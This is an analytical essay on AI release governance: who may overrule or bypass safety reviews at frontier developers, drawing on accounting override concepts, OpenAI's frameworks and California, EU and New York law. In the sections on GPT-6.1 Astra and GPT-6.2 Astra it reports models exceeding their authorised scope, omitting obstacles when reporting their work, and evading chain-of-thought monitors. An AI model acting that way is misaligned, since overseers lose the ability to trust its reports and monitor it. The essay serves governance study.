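# Overruling and Bypassing AI Safety Reviews: Executive Authority, Records and Board Oversight

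## The difference between overruling a safety review and bypassing it

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. At some of these companies, an internal safety group then recommends for or against release, and a senior executive decides. The executive may have the power to overrule the group. An executive may also bypass the group by releasing a model without its advice, or with advice based on less testing than the company's own rules require. Customers receive the same model either way, so outsiders can easily confuse overruling with bypassing.

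Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and company policy requires the safety group to review every such model. The group spends three weeks on the review and recommends against release because outside testers twice got the model to write working attack code. The chief executive reads the objection and replies in a two-page note that engineers have closed both loopholes, staff will watch accounts for misuse, and she judges the remaining danger tolerable. She signs the note, sends it to the group and releases the model on Monday.

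If the chief executive releases the same model on the same Monday without asking the group, and its members learn of the release from the company's blog, she has bypassed a review. In the earlier case, the note shows that she overruled one.

The policy in this story is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model risks it tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a real example. Its second version, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on its way, so the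 2025 text is evidence of how a developer has divided these powers, but OpenAI may divide them differently in the next version.

A pre-deployment review consists of the tests, reports and expert judgement that a framework requires before a developer releases a model or deploys it widely inside the company. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's staff compile a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. For a model that may cross a danger threshold, they add a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur, which protections guard against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. Both reports go to OpenAI's internal safety advisory body, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which examines the evidence. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI now reviews a model more than once. *Managing frontier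 AI risk*, a post the company published in November 2026, describes one safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees and another before it goes to the public. The post cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that OpenAI held back because more time was needed to meet the company's safety standards.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Risk acceptance is a named person's decision that this risk is tolerable and that the release may go ahead. Somebody has to make that decision because the frameworks do not require residual risk to be zero. OpenAI's 2025 standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, assessors weigh the scale of a possible harm against its probability and then leave a safety margin. Two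 competent people can read the same reports and disagree about words like "sufficiently", so a decision against the advisory body is not improper in itself.

### Override and intervention in accounting

Auditors have established terms for describing managers who depart from their own company's rules. The terms come from COSO (the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission), a private-sector body in the United States that publishes guidance on internal control, the procedures that keep a company's operations, reporting and legal compliance in order. According to KPMG's handbook *Internal control over financial reporting*, COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) is the predominant framework in practice.

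COSO separates two acts that can look alike when they happen. Management override means overruling prescribed procedures "for illegitimate purposes", with the aim of gaining personally or making the organisation's performance or compliance look better than it is. Typical motives include meeting a sales target that decides bonuses, raising the company's value before a public offering, and hiding a breach of the law. Management intervention means departing from prescribed controls for a legitimate purpose. COSO considers it necessary because nobody can design a process that anticipates every risk and condition. A finance director who books next quarter's sales this quarter is overriding a control. She is intervening if she hires an emergency supplier without the usual three quotes after a flood wrecks the warehouse, then reports it to the finance committee.

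Interventions and overrides differ in their purpose, in whether the manager acts openly, and in whether the right people hear of it. Only purpose is part of the definition. COSO qualifies the other two differences, writing that interventions are "generally overt" and either follow policies and procedures or come to the notice of "appropriate personnel", while overrides usually go undocumented and undisclosed. A manager who falsifies accounts has therefore committed an override even if they keep careful notes of it.

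In practice, auditors often have to infer a hidden purpose from visible signs. ICAEW's *Addressing the risk of management override in an ISA (UK) audit* (2018), guidance from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, treats override as a fraud risk present in every organisation, and auditors must test for it however honest the managers seem. Among the warning signs it lists for unusual transactions are inadequate documentation and managers' failure to discuss the transactions with the people responsible for governance. Neither sign proves fraud, but an auditor can check for both without knowing what the managers intended.

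### Where the distinction fits AI releases and where it fails

Secret evasion fits COSO's account almost exactly. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on a launch date might alter a test score so that the model appears to fall below the threshold for extra safeguards. His purpose would be illegitimate, and he would hide the change from anyone who could object. The motive of concealing a legal breach can also apply, since OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet statutory duties and a false score could hide a failure to meet them.

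COSO's distinction between intervention and override works much less well when a leader openly skips a review. A chief executive might tell a staff meeting that a rival launches on Thursday, that there is no time for the safety group, and that she takes responsibility. She conceals nothing and sincerely believes that the company needs the launch. By COSO's criteria, this looks more like intervention than override, yet the tests never took place, and her openness doesn't supply the missing evidence. When a manager openly makes an irregular payment, a colleague can still examine the invoice a month later, but a skipped safety review leaves nothing comparable to examine.

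The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Management Override* uses "override" more broadly than COSO does, and includes officials who have "too many important things to do" to comply with internal controls. Such an official may have no dishonest aim, and so would not be overriding controls in COSO's sense. He is hardly intervening either, because COSO allows intervention for non-standard events, and a busy schedule is not one.

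Another problem arises when someone records a decision he had no authority to make. Suppose the safety group finishes its review and objects, but the head of product, who isn't allowed to accept residual risk, writes a thorough memo accepting it, copies in the group, the chief executive and the board, and ships the product. He has acted openly and for an ordinary business reason. COSO expects interventions to follow policies and procedures, but its wording allows disclosure as an alternative, so it doesn't quite cover his case. Disclosure may be good enough for a one-off payment, but not when the question is who may accept a risk of mass casualties on a company's behalf.

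Purpose is also hard to use as a test, because a chief executive who releases a model over an objection may honestly believe it is safe and also stand to gain from the launch through her shares. Since almost every release serves the company's commercial interest, a test based on personal gain would condemn nearly all releases or, if applied leniently, none.

### Four questions

Four questions avoid most of these difficulties, because each asks for a fact that an outsider with access to the company's files could establish.

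- Did the company complete the review that its framework required?
- Did the person who decided have the authority to do so?
- Did that person record the decision when making it?
- Did someone able to reverse the decision learn of it in time?

The questions about the record and about reversal are stricter versions of COSO's criteria of openness and disclosure. The other two come from two cases that COSO's criteria miss, the openly skipped review and the memo from the head of product. None of the four questions covers motive, so an executive could satisfy all of them and still act out of greed. But someone who can reverse the decision and knows of it in time can ask about motive, and is better placed to do so than an outsider reading the file years later.

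"Someone able to reverse it" is narrower than COSO's "appropriate personnel". COSO describes its framework as a way to help managers and to help boards oversee them, which suggests that when the chief executive makes the decision, the board has to be told. If she tells only her subordinates, she has been open about the decision, but nobody she has told can stop her. At OpenAI, the board can reverse a release decision, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review one.

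Timing matters more here than in accounting, where a company can restate false figures. One of OpenAI's criteria for the risks it tracks most closely is that people would feel the harm immediately, or that no feasible measure could prevent it. If the board learns of a release carrying such a risk a month later, it may be too late to undo the harm.

The invented cases come out as follows.

| Case | Review complete? | Authority? | Recorded at the time? | Someone able to reverse it knew in time? |
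|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive answers the objection and ships | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown: the story leaves out the board |
| Chief executive never asks the group | No | To release, yes; to drop the review, no | No | No |
| Chief executive announces that she is skipping the review | No | Depends on the framework | Only if someone wrote it down | Only if the board heard before launch |
| Head of product signs a memo accepting the risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the board read it before launch |
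| Manager alters a test score | No, since the findings are false | No | No | No |

The chief executive with the two-page note may still have acted improperly. She told the safety group, which already knew its own objection and could not stop her. Whether her overrule was procedurally legitimate depends on whether she also told someone who could, and the story doesn't say.

Judging whether a review was complete also requires the framework that was in force on the day. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, leadership may decide without the SAG's participation, so a release without consulting the group is not automatically a breach, although it was one at the invented company. According to the November 2026 post, OpenAI's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which could mean that this review is optional or that it is routine. If the group has asked for another week of tests and the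 executive ships the next morning, the review is unfinished and she has no recommendation to overrule.

### Why the outcome settles none of them

Whether a review was overruled or bypassed depends on what people did and knew while someone could still have stopped the release. If the review was missing, a year without harm does not change that. A company can follow every procedure and still decide badly, and COSO makes a related distinction when it lists faulty human judgement and management override as separate limits of internal control.

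The outcome of a release is some evidence of whether the decision was wise, but it doesn't show whether the chief executive had read the safety group's objection. A single good outcome is also very weak evidence. Suppose the group put the chance of serious harm at one in fifty and she put it at one in five hundred. If nothing goes wrong, the odds that her estimate was the better one rise by less than 2 per cent (a factor of 0.998/0.98). If harm follows, the odds shift tenfold towards the group's estimate. A run of releases without serious harm is therefore weak support for an executive's judgement, while one disaster is strong evidence against it.

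Repeated outcomes can be more useful than a single one. Under ICAEW's guidance, auditors compare managers' earlier estimates with the results to check for a consistent bias. A board could do the same with an executive who has accepted residual risk a dozen times, provided she wrote down her estimates when she made them.

### Overrule, bypass and waiver

An overrule is a decision against the advisory body's recommendation, made after the review by someone with the authority to make it. A bypass is the release of a model without the required review, or after someone without authority has narrowed the review's scope, shortened it or changed its findings. The head of product's memo is an unauthorised release rather than an overrule or a bypass, because he lacked authority and the review was complete. The term "management override" is best kept for accounting, because an executive who openly overrules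 a safety group is doing something closer to what COSO means by intervention.

A waiver is different again, because it gives permission not to meet a stated requirement. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires that any model reaching its "High" capability threshold have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risk before deployment. If the SAG finds that the safeguards fall short and the chief executive concludes that they are adequate, she overrules the group but still claims that the model meets the requirement. If she agrees that they fall short and wants to deploy the model anyway, she needs a waiver, and the power to make the final judgement does not obviously include the power to grant one. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring the risk down. An executive can dispute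 whether a model exceeds that limit, but the text gives her no evident way to release one that she concedes is above it.

This gives an executive a reason to present a waiver as a disagreement if she lacks the power to grant waivers. She only has to write that the safeguards are sufficient, which is hard to disprove because "sufficiently" is vague. Any reasons she gave at the time are the best evidence of whether she rejected the group's finding or accepted it and shipped anyway.

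OpenAI's 2025 framework contains one provision that resembles a waiver. If another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability (Critical being the more dangerous level) without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. The provision changes the requirement for a whole area of capability rather than excusing a single launch, so an executive who privately invoked it to release one model would be acting outside its terms.

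## Who may decide against safety advice under developers' frameworks

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership "can approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. One person may therefore release a model against the group's advice without breaking the company's rules on who decides.

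OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in it, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026. No new version seems to have appeared by mid-November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, the company's new flagship, was its first model to reach the Critical level. For the framework that defines that level, it linked to the April 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's newer safety practices as still in progress, but this may or may not be the rewritten Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still rating models High or Critical under the Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-6.2 in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI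 lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

The April 2025 text is therefore the newest published account of who decides, but it is becoming outdated. OpenAI said in the text that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and Astra appears to have reached that level before an update was published.

### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally, and any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees will use it. It also covers major changes to how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. In unclear cases, the SAG has the final say on whether the framework applies. This is one of the few points on which the group decides rather than advises,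 and it matters because a launch outside the framework never produces a recommendation for anyone to overrule. The rule is in tension with a later one that gives Leadership "all final decisions". OpenAI doesn't explain which rule would prevail if the chief executive thought a launch was exempt and the group disagreed.

Staff then run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, at which a dangerous capability may be present. The results go into the Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them. The SAG considers both the scores and how sound the tests were. It may conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it may ask for a "deep dive", which is slower and more expensive and can involve specialists trying to misuse the model or outside evaluators running laboratory studies.

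An executive and the SAG could already disagree at this stage. OpenAI says that the SAG determines the finding about capability but only recommends the follow-up, so it is unclear whether an executive may reject the finding. If she may, a model that she declares to be below the High threshold would no longer need the safeguards required for High models, and there would be no debate over whether those safeguards are good enough. Overruling the SAG at this point would also attract less attention than doing so just before a launch.

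If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG reviews the Safeguards Report. In judging whether the protections are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have already released, so a competitor's release can affect what the SAG recommends for OpenAI's model.

The group then recommends deployment, requests more evaluation, or calls for stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. These options don't include a plain "do not release", so an objection takes the form of conditions, which OpenAI wants the group to keep as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. An executive can therefore accept part of an objection. Suppose the SAG advises OpenAI to limit a model to vetted security firms, monitor accounts and repair a weakness in the model's refusals. The chief executive orders the monitoring and the repair,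 then opens the model to every paying customer. She has followed most of the advice. But if the group thought the safeguards adequate only with restricted access, she has overruled its judgment about whether the model was safe to release, and a count of outright rejections would not include her decision.

Disagreement within the SAG may also go unreported to Leadership. The SAG's chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG", and the framework does not require anyone to tell Leadership what a minority, or even a majority, of members thought. If five of six members opposed a launch and the chair favoured it, the SAG's official recommendation could be to release, and an executive who followed it would not have overruled anyone.

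### Who makes the final decision

The SAG sends all of its recommendations to Leadership, which decides whether to launch and whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that introduced the 2025 version, describes the same arrangement, in which the group gives guidance and Leadership makes the final decisions.

The power to designate someone else makes it harder to check who had authority. The head of product who signed his own memo in the earlier example had no authority. At OpenAI he would have it if the chief executive had designated him, since OpenAI sets no limit on whom the chief executive may choose. The framework also does not require the chief executive to put the designation in writing or publish it, so an outsider who knew who had approved a launch might still be unable to tell whether that person was entitled to approve it.

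Leadership also controls the body that advises it. It appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and chooses the chair, a post that OpenAI expects to rotate. Leadership funds the work on safeguards. The SAG makes recommendations on proposed changes to the framework, and Leadership decides whether to make the changes.

The SAG depends on staff to test models and write the reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. If the newspaper was right, the SAG may have kept all its formal powers while losing some of the people who supplied its evidence.

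The Frontier Governance Framework adds little about who decides. In it, OpenAI promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable but does not say who accepts them. It refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment.

| Question | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | The SAG | The SAG and external experts |
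| Who decides? | The chief executive or a designee | Not stated |
| May the decider reject the advice? | Yes, expressly | Not stated |
| Who must hear of a rejection? | Nobody by name, though the SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions | Not stated |

OpenAI's employees are better placed than the public to notice when the company rejects advice from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Preparedness Framework lets them request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and they could compare that summary with what the company shipped. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish an account of its testing and its reasons for deploying, but it doesn't promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise without disclosing that its own experts had objected.

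These arrangements may not apply at other developers. OpenAI's footnotes cite Anthropic's policy as a parallel for the two reports, and Meta's framework as a source for OpenAI's criteria on which risks to track. But they don't show who makes the final decision at Anthropic or Meta, or at Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. That has to be checked in each company's current framework.

### Deciding without the group

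Under OpenAI's framework, Leadership can reject the SAG's advice and can also make decisions without the SAG's participation. OpenAI clarifies the second power at the end of its list of the SAG's responsibilities, adding that the group therefore cannot "filibuster", a term from the United States Senate, where a minority can block a vote by prolonging debate.

On a broad reading, this sentence lets the chief executive release a model without consulting the SAG. The wording supports that reading because OpenAI attaches no conditions to "decisions" and doesn't require the group to have caused any delay. Strictly, such a release wouldn't be a bypass, because the framework would not have required the consultation. It wouldn't be an overrule either, since the group would have made no recommendation to reject.

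On the narrow reading, the passage only rules out a filibuster. The SAG can't stop a launch by refusing to finish its work, but it must have the chance to do that work. Several other passages favour this reading. OpenAI makes the SAG responsible for reviewing the reports for each deployment that the framework covers, and it describes Leadership's final decisions as "informed by SAG's recommendations". That phrase would mean little if Leadership could routinely decide before any recommendation existed. Drafters also use "for the avoidance of doubt" to clarify a rule they have already laid down, so it would be an odd way to introduce a major exception.

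The narrow reading is better, but it offers less protection than it appears to. Suppose the SAG asks for three more weeks of testing and the launch is on Thursday. Under the framework, the executive who wants to launch decides whether the group has a good reason to wait or is stalling. The two readings clearly lead to different conclusions only when the group never received the reports or had no real time to read them, which the narrow reading alone treats as a breach of the framework.

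Even on the broad reading, the filibuster clause excuses only the absence of the SAG. OpenAI still requires automated evaluations of every covered model before deployment, and it requires sufficient safeguards for High models whether or not the SAG takes part. A chief executive therefore could not rely on the clause to release an untested model.

OpenAI's later documents don't resolve the ambiguity. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes its written justification as informed by recommendations from the SAG and external experts, "as available and appropriate". If that qualification applies only to the external experts, the SAG's advice is always part of the process, but if it applies to both, OpenAI could write a justification without the SAG. In the November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which suggests the second reading but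 doesn't confirm it.

### Should the group have a veto?

The strongest reason to keep the SAG advisory is accountability. When one named person accepts the risk, the board, a court or the public knows whom to question. If a release needs the agreement of both an executive and a committee, the executive can later say they trusted the experts, and the experts can say they assumed the executive had weighed everything else. Another reason is that the SAG assesses only severe harm, while a decision to release also involves benefits that the group isn't asked to measure. Caution can also harm safety. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI tightened its default limits on cybersecurity help and acknowledged, as Infobae reported, that this restricts some legitimate research into software flaws.

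Deadlock is a weaker reason for letting Leadership decide without the SAG. A company sometimes has to act before a committee can meet, for example to withdraw a dangerous model at midnight. That is a reason to let an executive restrict a model without the group, but it gives little support for letting her release one. OpenAI could deal with stalling just as well by giving the SAG ten working days and allowing Leadership to proceed if it had no answer by then. The framework already has a fast track, which OpenAI reserves for cases where a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. OpenAI could presumably also speed up a review to meet a launch date, without skipping it.

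The case for a veto starts with commercial pressure. The person who makes the final decision also has to bring in revenue, keep up with competitors and satisfy investors, and she will feel the effects of delay sooner and more certainly than those of a rare catastrophe. In California's lawsuit over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested this claim. It concerns how the company ran experiments rather than how it approved releases, but the same pressures would affect both.

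A veto for the SAG helps only if the group makes different mistakes from the chief executive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would wrongly approve one in ten dangerous models. If their errors are independent, requiring both to approve a model cuts the share of dangerous models that get through from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. But if each would also wrongly hold back one in ten safe models, the share of safe models delayed rises from 10 to 19 per cent. If the SAG makes the same errors as the chief executive, the share of dangerous models that get through stays at 10 per cent.

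Whether the veto is worth the needless delays it causes depends on how rare dangerous models are and how much damage they do. If one model in fifty is dangerous, the veto causes 49 needless delays for each dangerous release it prevents. If every dangerous release does $200 billion of damage, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the veto prevents more damage than it costs as long as each delay costs less than about $4 billion. If only one dangerous release in ten does that much damage, the threshold falls to about $400 million, and a large developer might plausibly lose that much by postponing a flagship model. The argument for a veto is therefore good but not overwhelming, and someone who thinks dangerous models are much rarer than one in fifty could reasonably reject it.

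Advice could bring the same benefit as a veto if the chief executive gave way whenever the group was right and she was wrong, but she is least likely to see that she should give way in those cases.

OpenAI's arrangement is weakest in assuming that the SAG is independent. Its members judge launches that matter greatly to the people who appointed them, and they need those people's approval to serve another year. This can affect the advice even if every member is willing to disagree, because leadership may prefer colleagues whose sense of acceptable risk resembles its own. Giving the SAG a veto wouldn't by itself fix this and could make it worse, because an executive who needs the group's consent has more reason to pick agreeable members than one who can ignore it. Longer terms or appointment by the board would probably improve the advice more than giving the same appointees a veto, and would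 leave the final decision with one accountable person.

### What the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what kind of work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off between making a model respect limits and keeping it from lazily giving up at the first obstacle, and said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

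The public learned from a named official which model OpenAI had withheld, what was wrong with it and which competing goal made the problem hard to fix. That is fairly informative for a company explaining a product it didn't launch. But The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision first, and it isn't clear how much OpenAI would have volunteered. Its promise in the Preparedness Framework to publish test results and reasons applies to major deployments, so it doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company.

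Jain's statement did not reveal who had advised against release or who had made the decision. At least four accounts fit what OpenAI said:

- The SAG found the safeguards inadequate, and Leadership agreed.
- The SAG asked for more evaluation, and Leadership chose to wait.
- The SAG recommended release, and Leadership refused.
- Safety staff stopped the model before it reached the SAG.

The third would be an overrule in the cautious direction, which the framework allows as freely as one in the other direction. The fourth is quite plausible, because the faults that Jain described need not amount to severe harm. A model that exceeds its instructions while tidying a customer's files is a serious product failure, but it causes no deaths, and OpenAI may have held the model back under ordinary quality and alignment standards that don't involve the SAG. Jain's role is also unclear. As head of safety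 systems, Jain might have advised on the decision, made it as the chief executive's designee, or only explained it to reporters.

The episode therefore shows that safety concerns can stop a launch at OpenAI. It is poor evidence that the SAG can.

In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards at length. The blogger thezvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. It was also the first model OpenAI had released externally that reached High for AI self-improvement. The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before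 it acts.

The first of those faults resembles one of the two that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. OpenAI didn't necessarily lower its standard, since the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra and the withheld model may have been much worse. Still, somebody weighed a known weakness in honest reporting and judged it tolerable. In the passages on risk levels that thezvi quotes, OpenAI writes "we determined" and names nobody. He praises the company for reporting the problems plainly but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. An outsider can form that opinion from a system card but can't learn from it whether anyone in the SAG agreed, and OpenAI has no obligation to publish that.

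Readily available reporting contains no confirmed case of OpenAI's leadership rejecting a SAG recommendation. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a rejection would normally stay private unless an employee, a journalist or a court revealed it. In the California case, the state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and complains that the company has answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted communications. If the state obtains fuller records, they may show what the SAG advised and how leadership responded.

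## Requirements that an executive cannot waive

If a company requires sufficient safeguards before any release, an executive who overrules her experts on whether the safeguards are sufficient is disputing their judgement. She would need a waiver to be excused from the requirement itself.

A chief executive can reject a finding that safeguards are insufficient only for reasons that bear on the safeguards themselves. Suppose the SAG finds that a model's filters stop too few requests for attack code. The chief executive can answer that the group tested an old version of the filters, or that account monitoring will catch the users who get through. She might also say that the company needs the revenue this quarter, or that the model will help far more hospitals than it harms. These could be good reasons to release the model, but they don't show that its safeguards are sufficient, so an executive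 who relies on them is setting the requirement aside.

### What OpenAI's leadership can do after a negative finding

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states that models with High capability "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment. It also puts Leadership in charge of "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". The two passages are hard to reconcile when the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds the safeguards insufficient.

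On a strict reading, the SAG's finding is binding. OpenAI makes the group responsible for assessing whether the safeguards are sufficient and calls the result a determination, so perhaps Leadership may accept only the risk that remains once the SAG is satisfied. But in the change log at the end of the framework, OpenAI describes the SAG as making "expert recommendations on safeguard adequacy", which counts against this reading because Leadership can reject recommendations.

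On a loose reading, "all final decisions" includes a decision to release a model whose safeguards everyone agrees are inadequate. That reading would leave the words "must have" with very little meaning. The phrase about residual risk does not require such a broad reading, because safeguards that sufficiently reduce a risk still leave some of it to accept.

The best reading lies between these. Leadership may decide that the SAG is wrong about whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it has no power to release a model while agreeing that they aren't. After a negative finding it can therefore:

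- add the safeguards that the SAG proposed, or restrict the release, and ask the group to look again
- order more tests
- reject the finding and declare the safeguards sufficient, which is an overrule
- change the requirement, either by amending the framework or by using the provision on competitors' models described earlier

An executive will seldom need to waive a requirement that uses the word "sufficiently" if she can decide what it means. OpenAI's staff are supposed to make the word more precise by choosing a measure and an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. Suppose they decide in March that a model must refuse 95 per cent of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals), and in June it refuses 91.5 per cent. The chief executive can still argue that other protections make up the difference, but she has to explain why the model missed its target.

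The threshold in that example is invented, but in September OpenAI did report a share of 91.5 per cent for Astra on its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's post included no threshold, so readers could see that Astra had improved but not whether it had passed.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that did $5 billion in damage would meet this threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's threshold for "severe harm", which is hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI has promised not to deploy a model whose residual systemic risk exceeds acceptable levels, so an executive may be unable to release a model even if it satisfies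 the Preparedness Framework.

### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model. The Act doesn't specify who makes that decision or what happens if the reviewers object, so an executive may overrule them if the framework allows it. But if the framework prohibits releases above a certain level of risk and an executive waives that limit, the developer breaks state law by releasing the model.

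OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Act, so California can enforce the promise about residual risk. It is less clear whether the state can enforce the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's statement that the two documents together describe its practices would help a prosecutor. But OpenAI also presents the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires, and could use that in its defence.

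SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who tells a colleague that the safeguards fall short and then announces that they are sufficient is disguising a waiver as a disagreement, and she will struggle to show good faith. The exception will probably protect her if she believes the safeguards are sufficient and can produce her evidence.

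The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. If a developer loses $10 million for each day it delays a launch (an invented but modest figure), one maximum penalty costs it about as much as two and a half hours of delay. The investigation and publicity would probably deter the developer more than the fine would.

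The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stricter about waivers. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria from their own frameworks and a safety margin. Otherwise, they must take measures such as withholding or restricting the model, or adding mitigations and assessing it again. They must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they found the risks acceptable. However, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the Code doesn't require the person who makes that decision to agree with the company's safety experts.

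The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have found a release unlawful under that rule even if the chief executive sincerely thought the model safe. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027.

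| Law | May an executive overrule the experts? | Must the developer explain itself? | May it release a model that it concedes is too risky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, if its framework allows this | It must publish summaries of its risk assessments | Only if its framework allows this |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, to the AI Office | No |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Yes, if its framework allows this | Much as in California | Only if its framework allows this |

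Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits. An auditor who compared a developer's conduct with its framework could catch a missing review or a release that nobody had authority to approve. But the auditor would have no reason to object if OpenAI's chief executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group, because the company's framework allows this.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also escape a requirement by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework requires at that level. (A misaligned model acts against its developer's or user's intentions.) The group argued that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by departing from its own framework. OpenAI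 answered that the wording was ambiguous, that it needed these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute concerns a table in which OpenAI lists risks in one column and safeguards in the next. The safeguards for High cyber capability include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy. The condition OpenAI relied on appears in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that a model able to get past its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

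OpenAI's reading makes some sense. If a risk arises only when a model is autonomous, a safeguard against that risk does nothing for a model that isn't.

Another table in the framework is harder to reconcile with it. There, OpenAI says it will require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category. One claim OpenAI allows in such a report is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. A model without long-range autonomy should therefore pass easily, but someone still has to write the report and show the test results. OpenAI titled the column "Potential response", which leaves it some room to argue that this was a plan and not yet a rule. Even so, the text supports the Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's.

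OpenAI's reading also added a condition to the framework's only trigger for safeguards against misalignment, which narrowed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's critical commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category in which reaching a threshold triggered these safeguards.

Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so the complaint could not lead to a penalty unless that office acted on it. California later sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

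OpenAI only had to resolve an ambiguity in its own favour to release GPT-5.3-Codex on this basis, so nobody needed to overrule the SAG or waive a requirement. The SAG has the final say on whether the framework covers a model, but OpenAI doesn't name anyone to decide what a requirement means once the framework applies. That probably falls to Leadership by default. OpenAI could reduce the suspicion this creates by publishing its interpretation before releasing the first model that depends on it.

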